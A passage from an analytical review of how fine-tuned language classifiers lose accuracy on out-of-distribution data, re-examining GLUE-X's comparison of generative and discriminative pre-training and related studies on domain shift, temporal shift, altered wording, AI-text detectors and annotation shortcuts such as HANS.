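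Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to the size of the shift and write that CoLA's test set differs most from its training data, but their own measurements do not support this. They passed sentences from each dataset through a model such as RoBERTa and compared the resulting vectors using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is near zero when two sets of vectors are similar. The distance from CoLA to the school exams is 0.23, while the distances from SST-2 to its four OOD sets are between 1.1 and 2.4. CoLA also shares more of its vocabulary with its OOD set than SST-2 does with any of its own. Across the eight tasks, the correlation between average distance and ELECTRA-large's decay is about −0.7, but it should be positive if larger shifts explained larger decay.

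With only eight tasks, this is weak evidence that distance reduces the loss, and there is no obvious reason why it should. More likely, these distances mostly reflect topic and length, which matter little for sentiment. A phone review and a film review have different subjects, but "superb" is praise in both. The exam questions superficially resemble the sentences in CoLA but contain different kinds of errors.

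### Comparing the two classes

Mean decay is 20.29% for the eleven discriminative models and 19.71% for the eight generative models. The discriminative mean hardly changes without ELECTRA, ALBERT and DistilBERT, which Yang and colleagues do not list as discriminative in their text. Average OOD scores are also nearly the same, at 67.20 for the discriminative models and 67.15 for the generative ones. The generative models have a lower decay only because their average ID score is lower, at 83.6 against 84.3.

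Welch's t-test compares the difference between two means with the amount of scatter within each group. The standard deviations of the decays are 1.79 and 1.80 points, which gives

t = (20.29 − 19.71) / √(1.79²/11 + 1.80²/8) ≈ 0.58 / 0.84 ≈ 0.7

If the two classes did not really differ, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.2-point advantage for the discriminative models to a 2.4-point advantage for the generative ones, which rules out a large advantage for either class but not a modest one.

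This calculation overstates the certainty of its result because it treats the nineteen models as independent. The three sizes of GPT-2 have the same design and training data, and all were pre-trained to predict the next word. If something about the web pages GPT-2 was trained on makes it fragile, all three scores are affected, and they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence against generative pre-training. The same is true of the three sizes of T5 and the two of BART. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, so it is not fully independent of BERT either.

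A more cautious approach is to average each family and count it once. There are then six discriminative families and three generative ones:

| Family | Class | Mean decay |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | generative | 18.0% |
| RoBERTa | discriminative | 18.9% |
| ELECTRA | discriminative | 19.2% |
| BART | generative | 19.9% |
| XLNet | discriminative | 20.6% |
| ALBERT | discriminative | 20.9% |
| GPT-2 | generative | 21.3% |
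| BERT | discriminative | 21.4% |
| DistilBERT | discriminative | 22.8% |

The difference between the classes is now 0.9 points in favour of the generative families, but the confidence interval extends more than three points either way. Three families are too few to judge generative pre-training in general.

T5 and GPT-2, both generative, are 3.3 points apart, over five times the difference between generative and discriminative models. But the differences between families are not well established. Among the seven families with more than one size, the variation between families is only about twice what the variation within them would produce by chance, which is not statistically significant with so few models. ELECTRA contributes most of the variation within families.

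#### How the result depends on the grouping

Researchers disagree about which models are generative, so it is worth checking whether the result holds if the models are grouped differently, and whether it depends on a single model family or task.

| Comparison | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Classes as in GLUE-X | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| XLNet counted as generative | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Only ELECTRA counted as discriminative | 19.2% | 20.2% |
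| T5 left out | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| CoLA left out | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| MRPC left out | 18.7% | 18.8% |

XLNet's classification is the most doubtful because the model is autoregressive, like GPT-2. Counting it as generative reduces the difference between the classes from 0.58 to 0.34 points.

Clark and colleagues also call BERT's masked-word objective generative, which leaves ELECTRA as the only discriminative family in the table. By that definition, the discriminative models lose a point less than the others. The difference is entirely due to ELECTRA-large, because the two smaller ELECTRA models have an average decay of 20.6%. Leaving out T5 also reverses the result.

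MRPC is the one task on which the two classes clearly differ. The generative models lose 25.7% of their score and the discriminative models lose 30.4%. On the other seven tasks together, the two classes' losses are within a tenth of a point of each other. The generative advantage on MRPC comes from T5 and BART, which lose 21.0% and 24.7%. GPT-2 loses 31.1%, slightly more than the average discriminative model. If the advantage is real, it may have more to do with having both an encoder and a decoder than with being generative.

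T5 may also have had an unfair advantage on this task. Raffel and colleagues mixed labelled examples from the GLUE tasks, including MRPC and QQP, into the pre-training of the T5 models they released in 2019. The parameter counts in GLUE-X match those models. One of the OOD tests for MRPC contains 404,276 pairs from QQP, as many as QQP's training and validation sets combined. T5 had therefore probably learned from many of the same labelled pairs before Yang and colleagues tested it on them. This exposure is unlikely to fully explain T5's low decay, because BART did fairly well without it. But it is a reason not to treat the low decay as evidence for T5's pre-training objective.

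#### Adjusting for ID score

A straight line fitted to the nineteen pairs of scores gives a rough version of effective robustness. The fit uses raw scores rather than the probit scale because the averages mix accuracy with other metrics.

On this measure, the generative models are on average 0.4 points above the line and the discriminative ones 0.3 below it. This 0.7-point difference is more suggestive than the difference in decay, with a t of about 1.7, but it is still not significant by the usual standard. It again comes from T5, whose three models average 1.4 points above the line, while the other five generative models average 0.2 points below it. GPT-2's three sizes are almost exactly on the line, so their high decay is about what one would expect from their low ID scores. BERT and XLNet are both about 0.7 points below the line.

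Yang and colleagues also report that ID and OOD scores have a stronger linear relation among discriminative models than among generative ones. The correlations between the averages in the table are 0.98 for discriminative models and 0.96 for generative ones, a difference far too small to be meaningful with eleven models in one class and eight in the other. The earlier draft went further, claiming that the relation was strictly linear only for discriminative models and could be inverse for generative ones. The published version omits this claim from its discussion of related work.

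Fine-tuning settings could also affect the comparison. The best settings for T5 had learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.0003, while nearly all the other models used rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. This is reasonable, since different designs train best at different rates, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-training objective. Yang and colleagues also tested other tuning methods and compared the words that models and people rely on, which is relevant to the causes of the accuracy loss.

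### The human baseline

GLUE-X includes human scores so that readers can judge how much of the loss is due to harder test data. Yang and colleagues recruited annotators through a crowdsourcing company, gave them instructions and a few examples from the ID dataset, and asked them to label 1,000 examples from each OOD dataset. The annotators had a degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. Ten people labelled each SICK example, and two labelled each example from the other datasets. Their average agreement was 0.857.

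Human scores fall from 87.10 on ID data to 80.14 on OOD data, a relative decay of 8.0% (the paper prints 7.82%). ELECTRA-large beats the human baseline by two points in distribution and trails it by five and a half out of distribution. RoBERTa-large and T5-large show the same reversal. Taken at face value, the drop in human scores means that the OOD tests are harder for everyone, and that about half of ELECTRA-large's decay is a loss that people show too.

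The ID figure is less reliable than the OOD one. The paper gives no source for the 87.10, but it matches the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*. Their annotators were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and Nangia and Bowman call the result a conservative estimate. Their average also covers nine tasks, one of which GLUE-X leaves out. If this is the source, the 8% human decay comes from comparing different people on partly different tasks. The OOD annotators were also better qualified, so the loss could have been larger than 8% if the same people had done both.

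The OOD figure has problems too. In a footnote, Yang and colleagues write that they are still adjusting the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP. With the older scores for these tasks in their appendix, the average would be 81.31. Nearly half of the human lead over ELECTRA-large comes from CoLA, where the annotators scored 58.98 and the model 37.85. Without CoLA, the lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.3. Humans are ahead on five tasks, and the best models are ahead on SST-2, QNLI and STS-B by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

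These difficulties are common. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the human baselines of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, are unreliable. For some of its tasks, the baseline comes from only 100 test examples, each labeled by a majority vote among five workers. At 85% accuracy, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of seven points either way. GLUE-X's samples of 1,000 reduce that to about two points. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person, so these five-worker baselines are not directly comparable with GLUE-X's, which come from two annotators.

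The human scores are therefore good evidence that the models lose more than people do on some tasks, especially grammar and natural language inference, but much weaker evidence of exactly how much more.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Yang and colleagues also tested two larger OpenAI models without fine-tuning them: text-davinci-003, which the paper calls GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo. The abstract's count of 21 models includes these two. Each prompt contained one randomly chosen ID example per label, and the results cover 1,000 examples per task.

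| Model | ID score | OOD score | Absolute gap | Relative decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 76.49 | 64.98 | 11.51 points | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.39 | 66.90 | 11.49 points | 14.7% |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.56 points | 16.3% |
| Humans | 87.10 | 80.14 | 6.96 points | 8.0% |

The paper lists absolute gaps for the GPT models but relative decays for the others. This makes the GPT models look much more robust than ELECTRA-large, with falls of about 11.5 against 16.33. On the same scale, their advantage over it is less than two percentage points.

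The appendix's discussion of OOD scores contains a mistake in the opposite direction. It describes GPT-3.5's score of 66.90 as slightly lower than ELECTRA-large's score of 69.68. The 69.68 is left over from the earlier draft, where it was the average on the old test sets. ELECTRA-large's task scores in the same appendix average about 74.7, so GPT-3.5 is nearly eight points behind.

Even so, GPT-3.5 held up better than expected from its ID score. It had a lower ID score than all nineteen fine-tuned models, but a higher OOD score than eleven of them. Extending the line through the fine-tuned models slightly, to GPT-3.5's ID score of 78.39, gives an expected OOD score of about 60.5. GPT-3.5 scored 6.4 points above that, which puts it much farther from the line than any fine-tuned model. Its sentiment score did not drop, at 95.75 on SST-2 and 95.92 on the other reviews.

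Part of the reason may be that "in-distribution" means something different for these models. Fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT's parameters to thousands of examples from SST-2, including that dataset's peculiarities. GPT-3.5 received two examples in the prompt, so it had much less opportunity to learn those peculiarities and less accuracy to lose when they no longer applied. Any test data in the two models' pre-training could also have raised both scores, and these results don't show which it would raise more.

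Yuan and colleagues later found a similar pattern on BOSS. With enough ID training data, fine-tuned models did significantly better than prompted large language models on ID examples, while the prompted models did better on OOD examples. The GLUE-X results fit this pattern only partly, because the best fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5 on both ID and OOD examples. The GPT rows also can't isolate the effect of generative pre-training, because GPT-3.5 differs from ELECTRA-large in size, training data and, above all, how it learned the task, as well as in pre-training objective.

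## Other tests of fine-tuned models on new domains, later texts and altered wording

GLUE-X mostly tests models on texts from new sources. Other studies have tested fine-tuned models on harder changes of domain, on text from later years and on altered wording. Only three of the studies discussed here compare generative with discriminative pre-training, and in each of them the models also differ in size, training data or ordinary accuracy.

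### New domains

Pre-training makes classifiers more robust. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared five models of the BERT family with eight older ones, including a bag-of-words model (which ignores word order), LSTMs (which process a text one word at a time) and convolutional networks (which detect short patterns of words). The differences were largest on STS-B, the sentence-similarity task. When models trained on photo captions were given video captions, the correlation between an LSTM's scores and people's fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94.

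The results for film reviews are closer. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | SST-2 (ID) | IMDb (OOD) | Gap | IMDb (ID) | SST-2 (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 6.8 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.6 |
| LSTM (word2vec) | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 26.3 |
| Convolutional (GloVe) | 84.8 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 10.9 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
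| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.4 |

When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the convolutional network lost slightly less accuracy than BERT-base, though it was less accurate on both datasets. Training on IMDb and testing on SST-2 is more informative because the two models' ID accuracies differ by less than a point. BERT-base was 7.6 points more accurate on the SST-2 reviews, so higher ID accuracy doesn't fully explain its advantage.

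BERT-large lost at least as much accuracy as BERT-base in both directions, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more robust. RoBERTa-large, which is about the same size as BERT-large, lost less. They suggest that its larger and more varied pre-training data helped. The amount of data can't fully explain the advantage of pre-trained Transformers, because the GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

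They also warn that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. The evidence for this is thin. In a reading-comprehension test, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points going from CNN articles to Daily Mail articles, and BERT-base lost 6.6. In the other direction, DistilBERT gained 7.2 points and BERT-base gained 3.6, so the two models had the same average change. When trained on restaurant reviews for one cuisine and tested on reviews for the others, DistilBERT averaged 91.6% and BERT-base 90.5%. DistilBERT did slightly worse than BERT-base on MNLI, and its decay in GLUE-X was about a point higher.

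Some shifts hardly changed accuracy. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters. Its accuracy fell much more when it was trained on reviews of baby clothes and then predicted star ratings for music. All the pre-trained models in this study are encoders like BERT, so the results can't show whether GPT-2 or T5 would have done better.

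#### BOSS

BOSS, the harder benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, has five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. For sentiment, they began with seven candidate datasets and chose Amazon product reviews for training because that dataset is large and covers 29 product categories. To measure how similar the candidates were, they used a model called SimCSE to turn each text into a vector, then compared the datasets' average vectors. SST and IMDb scored 84.6 out of 100, one of the highest similarities of any pair, so Yuan and colleagues doubted that going from one to the other was much of a shift. They allowed only one dataset from each kind of source.

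Finally, they fine-tuned T5-large on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate, favouring datasets on which it did badly:

| Test data | Labels | Accuracy | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews) | 2 | 95.6% | no |
| IMDb | 2 | 92.7% | no |
| Amazon | 3 | 90.9% | as ID data |
| Yelp | 3 | 89.3% | no |
| SST | 3 | 75.2% | yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 3 | 49.9% | yes |
| DynaSent | 3 | 47.4% | yes |

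The same classifier could therefore appear almost perfectly robust or barely usable, depending on the test dataset. The third label, "neutral", probably explains part of this difference. Neutral reviews are usually the hardest to classify, and T5-large scored higher than it did on its own ID data only on the two datasets without them. DynaSent also includes sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. Both factors help reconcile the BOSS results with those of GLUE-X, where large models lost fewer than three points on sentiment. The GLUE-X reviews are all positive or negative, and nobody wrote them to be difficult.

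The next table gives the fine-tuned results for the three classification tasks. T5-3B has about four times as many parameters as T5-large. Decay is the drop from ID accuracy to the average of the three OOD accuracies.

| Task | Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracies | Relative decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | T5-large | 90.9 | DynaSent 47.4, SemEval 49.9, SST 75.2 | 36.8% |
| Sentiment | T5-3B | 90.6 | DynaSent 51.1, SemEval 50.9, SST 74.1 | 35.2% |
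| Toxicity | T5-large | 88.6 | AdvCivil 50.7, Implicit Hate 62.3, ToxiGen 65.7 | 32.8% |
| Toxicity | T5-3B | 86.3 | AdvCivil 60.8, Implicit Hate 63.1, ToxiGen 70.6 | 24.9% |
| Inference | T5-large | 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 | 49.1% |
| Inference | T5-3B | 90.6 | ANLI 46.0, ContractNLI 44.6, WANLI 65.2 | 42.7% |

Yuan and colleagues call the smaller model T5-base in one place, but its sentiment scores are identical to those they give for T5-large. They also print two sets of toxicity scores for it. Using the other set would reduce its decay to 27.3% and remove most of T5-3B's advantage on that task. T5-3B has a clearer advantage on inference, where its accuracy is 6.4 points higher out of distribution and only 1.2 points higher in distribution. On ANLI, whose second sentences were written by people to mislead a model, T5-large scores barely above the 33% expected from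 guessing.

The BOSS experiments varied model size, training length, the number of training examples and the number of trained parameters. For sentiment and most of the toxicity tests, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy at a slope below one, so the gap widened as models improved. In GLUE-X the slope was about 1.2. The results probably differ because BOSS includes barely trained models. A model that guesses is about equally inaccurate on ID and OOD data, so its gap starts near zero and can only grow.

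In natural language inference, OOD accuracy mostly fell at first and later rose, forming a V. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn to rely on shared words and later learn the real task. This is plausible, but on ANLI, their main example, the whole V lies between about 28% and 38%, close to guessing. On AdvCivil the relationship was negative throughout. AdvCivil consists of comments from the training source that a program altered until a classifier misclassified them, so the features that help on the original comments may lower accuracy on the altered ones.

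In BOSS, five standard methods for improving robustness did little better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best of them, FreeLB, trains on slightly altered word vectors and helped on just over half the datasets. For these three tasks, only T5 models were fine-tuned on the full training data, and the other large models answered from prompts. BOSS therefore does not compare fine-tuned generative models with fine-tuned discriminative ones.

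Newer encoders can also fail on new data. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) reports that ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, did best of six encoders on the clinical dataset it was fine-tuned on. With two possible labels, it was 72% accurate on that dataset and about 55% accurate on another.

### Later texts

In *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023) tested shift over time for LongEval, a competition on how well classifiers work on later texts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3 on about 50,000 tweets from 2016, automatically labeled as positive or negative. Human annotators labeled the test tweets, which came from 2016, 2018 and 2021.

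The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 combines the share of a label's examples that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct. The last column is the average relative decay for 2018 and 2021.

| Model | Parameters | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.687 | 6.7% |
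| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.742 | 0.679 | 0.681 | 8.4% |
| T5-base | 222 million | 0.738 | 0.674 | 0.697 | 7.1% |
| T5-large | 737 million | 0.747 | 0.682 | 0.725 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.675 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 0.725 | 0.689 | 0.687 | 5.1% |

Medina-Alias and Şimşek conclude that generative models outperform RoBERTa in most periods. The strongest evidence is that T5-large beat RoBERTa-large by 4.4 points in 2021, but T5-large has twice as many parameters. GPT-3's low decay is partly due to its lower starting scores. Averaged over the three years, babbage scores 0.692 and RoBERTa-base 0.695, although babbage is ten times larger. Curie is also practically tied with RoBERTa-large, despite being nineteen times larger.

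Most of these differences could be chance. The topic percentages in the paper imply that each test set has about 900 tweets, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly three points. Time may not explain the whole loss either, since four of the six models did better in 2021 than in 2018. RoBERTa-base scored 0.788 on a separate set of 2016 tweets used to choose its settings, and 0.727 on the 2016 test set. That difference is slightly larger than the model's drop from 2016 to 2018. The corresponding 2016 scores for babbage were 0.823 and 0.720.

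The amount of fine-tuning also mattered. In three runs of T5, the first few hundred steps taught the model to stop answering "neutral", but further training lowered its scores on the later tweets. Medina-Alias and Şimşek think the further training overwrote useful knowledge from pre-training. That can't be the only cause of decay, because the largest GPT-3, which they prompted without fine-tuning, had the highest decay, at just over 9%. They also cite earlier work by Alkhalifa and colleagues that included GPT-2 and found losses over time in every kind of model.

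To isolate changes in human writing, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained DistilBERT to tell human sentences from AI rewrites of them, using scientific abstracts from 2010. They then tested it on abstracts from each year up to 2020, before AI-written abstracts were common. It correctly classified 85.9% of the human sentences from 2010, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. The subjects of the abstracts may have changed as well as their style.

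A second detector, which estimates the AI-written share of a collection from word and phrase frequencies, put that share at 15.1% for the 2020 sentences, though the true share was presumably close to zero. Ren and colleagues largely avoided the problem by also training on unlabelled text from the test year, which kept DistilBERT's recognition of human sentences at about 90%. They did not compare encoders with generative models.

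### Altered wording

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2's representations, the vectors it computes for sentences, are more robust than those of BERT and T5. But the paper compares these vectors mainly to measure how much fine-tuning changed them. For each layer, it uses centred kernel alignment to compare which sentences had similar vectors before and after fine-tuning. The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match perfectly and 0 if they have nothing in common. It was mostly higher for GPT-2 than for BERT, so fine-tuning had changed GPT-2 less.

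The ranking for altered wording comes from task scores instead:

robustness = 1 − (clean score − altered score) / clean score

Neerudu and colleagues altered the GLUE test sentences in eight ways. They dropped nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word, swapped words, added irrelevant words, changed about one character in ten, and switched the gender of words. They measured robustness as a model's score on the altered sentences divided by its score on the clean ones, so a model that keeps its whole score gets 1 and a model that improves gets more than 1.

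The next table averages the eight robustness scores for five tasks and multiplies each average by the clean score to show how well the models did on altered text. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, STS-B the Pearson correlation, and the other tasks accuracy.

| Task | BERT, robustness | GPT-2, robustness | T5, robustness | BERT, altered score | GPT-2, altered score | T5, altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
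| CoLA | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SST-2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| MRPC | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| STS-B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| QQP | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

GPT-2 is the most robust of the three models on CoLA and MRPC, and the least robust on STS-B. The three are nearly equal on the other two tasks. But GPT-2 never clearly outscores the other two on the altered text, because its scores on the unaltered text are lower. On unaltered CoLA, for example, it scores 0.417 and BERT scores 0.564.

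The ratio also favours models that have learned little. A classifier that ignores the text and always gives the same answer has a perfect robustness of 1. On WNLI, a small task about what pronouns refer to, BERT scores 1.00 even when all the nouns or verbs are removed. Its clean accuracy is 65.1%, which is what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common label. On RTE, removing nouns barely affects GPT-2, but its clean accuracy is only 56.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

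Much of GPT-2's lead on MRPC comes from the character changes, where its robustness is 0.97 and BERT's is 0.43. These scores correspond to accuracies of about 70% for GPT-2 and 36% for BERT. Roughly two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so GPT-2 may have labeled nearly every misspelled pair a paraphrase, while BERT labeled nearly every one a non-paraphrase. GPT-2's higher accuracy would then come from defaulting to the more common label.

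Altering a sentence in CoLA can also make its label wrong. If a program deletes the noun from "The acting is superb", the result is ungrammatical, but the scoring still uses the original label. A model that correctly classifies "The is superb" as ungrammatical therefore loses points.

BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 are similar in size, so size does not explain the difference in their scores. However, Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT models that were already fine-tuned. Their results provide little evidence that generative pre-training protects against altered wording. The same small GPT-2 had the highest decay of the nineteen models in GLUE-X. Kasa and colleagues also tested classifiers with noisy text, but they trained their models from scratch.

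### Detectors of AI-written text

Detecting AI-written text is now a common classification task, and it involves severe distribution shifts because new language models appear every few months and people use detectors on every kind of writing. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a plain fine-tuned RoBERTa matches or beats specialised detectors on four benchmarks when the test data resembles the training data.

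One of the benchmarks, FAID, can be used to compare a new domain with new generators, the models that wrote the AI text. Its training data consists of student theses and paper abstracts, with AI text from four model families. The labels are human, AI and mixed.

| Test data | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same domains, same generators | 93.7% |
| Same domains, new generators | 92.7% |
| Essays from English exams, same generators | 72.7% |
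| Essays from English exams, new generators | 67.7% |

Performance drops by 21 points on the new domain but by only one point on the new generators. The essays are not inherently much harder to classify, since RoBERTa reached 91.5% on those from the familiar generators after further training on labelled essays.

Shen and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on nine of the ten domains in a benchmark called MAGE and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, the detector caught 59% of AI texts on average, compared with 80% in distribution. The rate ranged from 27% to 87% across the held-out domains. Detection could fall much further when the whole benchmark changed, as with a detector trained on peer reviews that caught 99.9% of AI-written reviews but 3.4% of the AI texts in MAGE.

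The detector's confidence scores did not reveal this problem. The detector gave 60% of 5,000 human texts from the unseen domains a probability of at least 0.95 of being AI-written. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a milder form of the problem in sentiment classifiers. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject 95% of texts from unrelated datasets would also reject 33% of film reviews with BERT-base and 43% with RoBERTa.

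Detectors handle new generators worse when their training data contains only one. Ren and colleagues trained DistilBERT detectors on sentences from a single language model each. The detectors almost always caught at least 89% of new sentences from the same model, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those from gpt-oss-120b. RoBERTa may have lost so little in FAID because its training data included four families of generators.

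Even very large training sets do not guarantee that a detector will work on text from new models. Pangram, a commercial detector trained on millions of texts, was near-perfect on text from older models. When GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram identified only 34% of the abstracts it wrote as fully or partly AI-written. The company reported 99.5% at the time, perhaps because it used longer texts or different prompts. A new version of Pangram in May did much better on the researchers' abstracts.

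These experiments show that encoders can fail badly, but they don't test decoders, which process text from left to right and include GPT-2 and most current large models. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (Jin, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs on short Chinese texts, along with fastText, a simple classifier that averages the vectors of words and short phrases.

| Model | Training accuracy | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
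|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.7% | 94.8% | 76.3% |
| BERT-large | 98.7% | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| fastText | 99.9% | 92.4% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | not given | not given | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | not given | 95.9% |

The two decoders at the bottom did far better on the test data, and Jin and colleagues attribute Qwen's success to its large-scale generative pre-training. The scale may matter more than the generative objective. Qwen has 7.6 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as either encoder, and was trained on trillions of tokens, whereas the Chinese RoBERTa was trained on fewer than six billion words. Jin and colleagues also updated all the encoders' parameters during fine-tuning but used LoRA for the decoders, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA may have limited overfitting.

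BERT and RoBERTa also differed from the decoders in output format. They filled in a masked word to indicate "human" or "algorithm", while the decoders used a classification head, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. All four models still predicted the label from the text.

Jin and colleagues apparently misdescribe the decoders when they write that the head used the first token's vector. In a left-to-right model, that vector would be identical for every text and the detector would perform no better than chance, so the code must have done something else. They also don't report the decoders' development accuracy, so readers can't calculate how much accuracy these models lost between the two sets. FastText's lead over both encoders suggests that individual words and phrases carried much of the information.

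A larger decoder does not always beat a smaller encoder. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same data with the same recipe, and an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion on MNLI, though this was measured without any distribution shift. Separating the effect of size from that of model type in the Chinese test would require running it with a decoder of about 330 million parameters, or with an encoder as large as Qwen.

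## Why fine-tuned classifiers lose accuracy on new data

A fine-tuned classifier may lose accuracy on new data because it learned a shortcut from the labelled examples, or because fine-tuning damaged useful features from pre-training. The new text may also be very different from the training data, although the size of the difference can be a poor predictor of the accuracy loss. The best evidence concerns shortcuts, and most of it comes from natural language inference, where the first sentence of a pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis.

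### Shortcuts in the training data

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI. For each premise, they were asked for one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers developed habits, some of which may have come from the instructions. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of true hypotheses in general. Workers often used "no" or "nobody" to write false hypotheses. To write one that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick".

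Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call these patterns annotation artefacts. They measured them by training fastText on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can really do the task without the premise, and always choosing the most common label gives about 35% accuracy, but fastText reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on hypotheses did better than always choosing the most common label in six of ten inference datasets.

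Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that were given both the premise and the hypothesis. DIIN, one of the best at the time, was 93.4% accurate on the SNLI examples that fastText had classified correctly and 72.7% accurate on the rest. Some of that difference may arise because the second set contains more examples that are difficult for whatever reason. DIIN still did much better than chance on the second set, so it had learned something besides the artefacts.

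Deleting the easy examples does not reliably fix the problem, because it can create new artefacts. If an engineer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will mostly appear with the other two labels. Li and colleagues' survey describes similar problems in other tasks. Some fact-checking models do well without seeing any evidence, and some reading-comprehension models answer a "when" question by finding a date.

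#### The word-overlap rule

A shortcut can also involve both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models label a hypothesis as true if all its words appear in the premise. They built the HANS dataset to test whether models follow this rule or two narrower versions of it. One applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the other when that run is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. HANS has 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, and the rule gives the wrong answer on half of them.

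| Rule | A pair where the rule fails | MNLI pairs for and against the rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 and 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 1,274 and 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Grammatical unit | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 and 58 | 98% | 16% |

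BERT-base was 84% accurate on MNLI's own test data. On the pairs where a rule fails, it did much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Three older models did about as badly or worse.

The difficulty of HANS doesn't explain BERT's scores, although people also find it harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% and were about equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise. Three linguists averaged 97%. Almost all of BERT's errors were on pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow, as one would expect if it had learned the heuristics HANS tests for.

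BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite Goldberg's finding that the same pre-trained model did well on subject-verb agreement, a task that requires finding the subject of a sentence. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, its accuracy was 0% on pairs with subject and object swapped. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI did not make clear how this information applies to inference.

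To test this, they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% in all six categories, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, the results were mixed. Accuracy on one omitted type, where a clause such as "that admired the senator" comes between subject and verb, rose from 1% to 93%. But BERT also learned a new shortcut. When the added data included passive sentences only with false hypotheses, BERT's accuracy on passives with true hypotheses fell from 100% to 0%.

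### How training favours the shortcut

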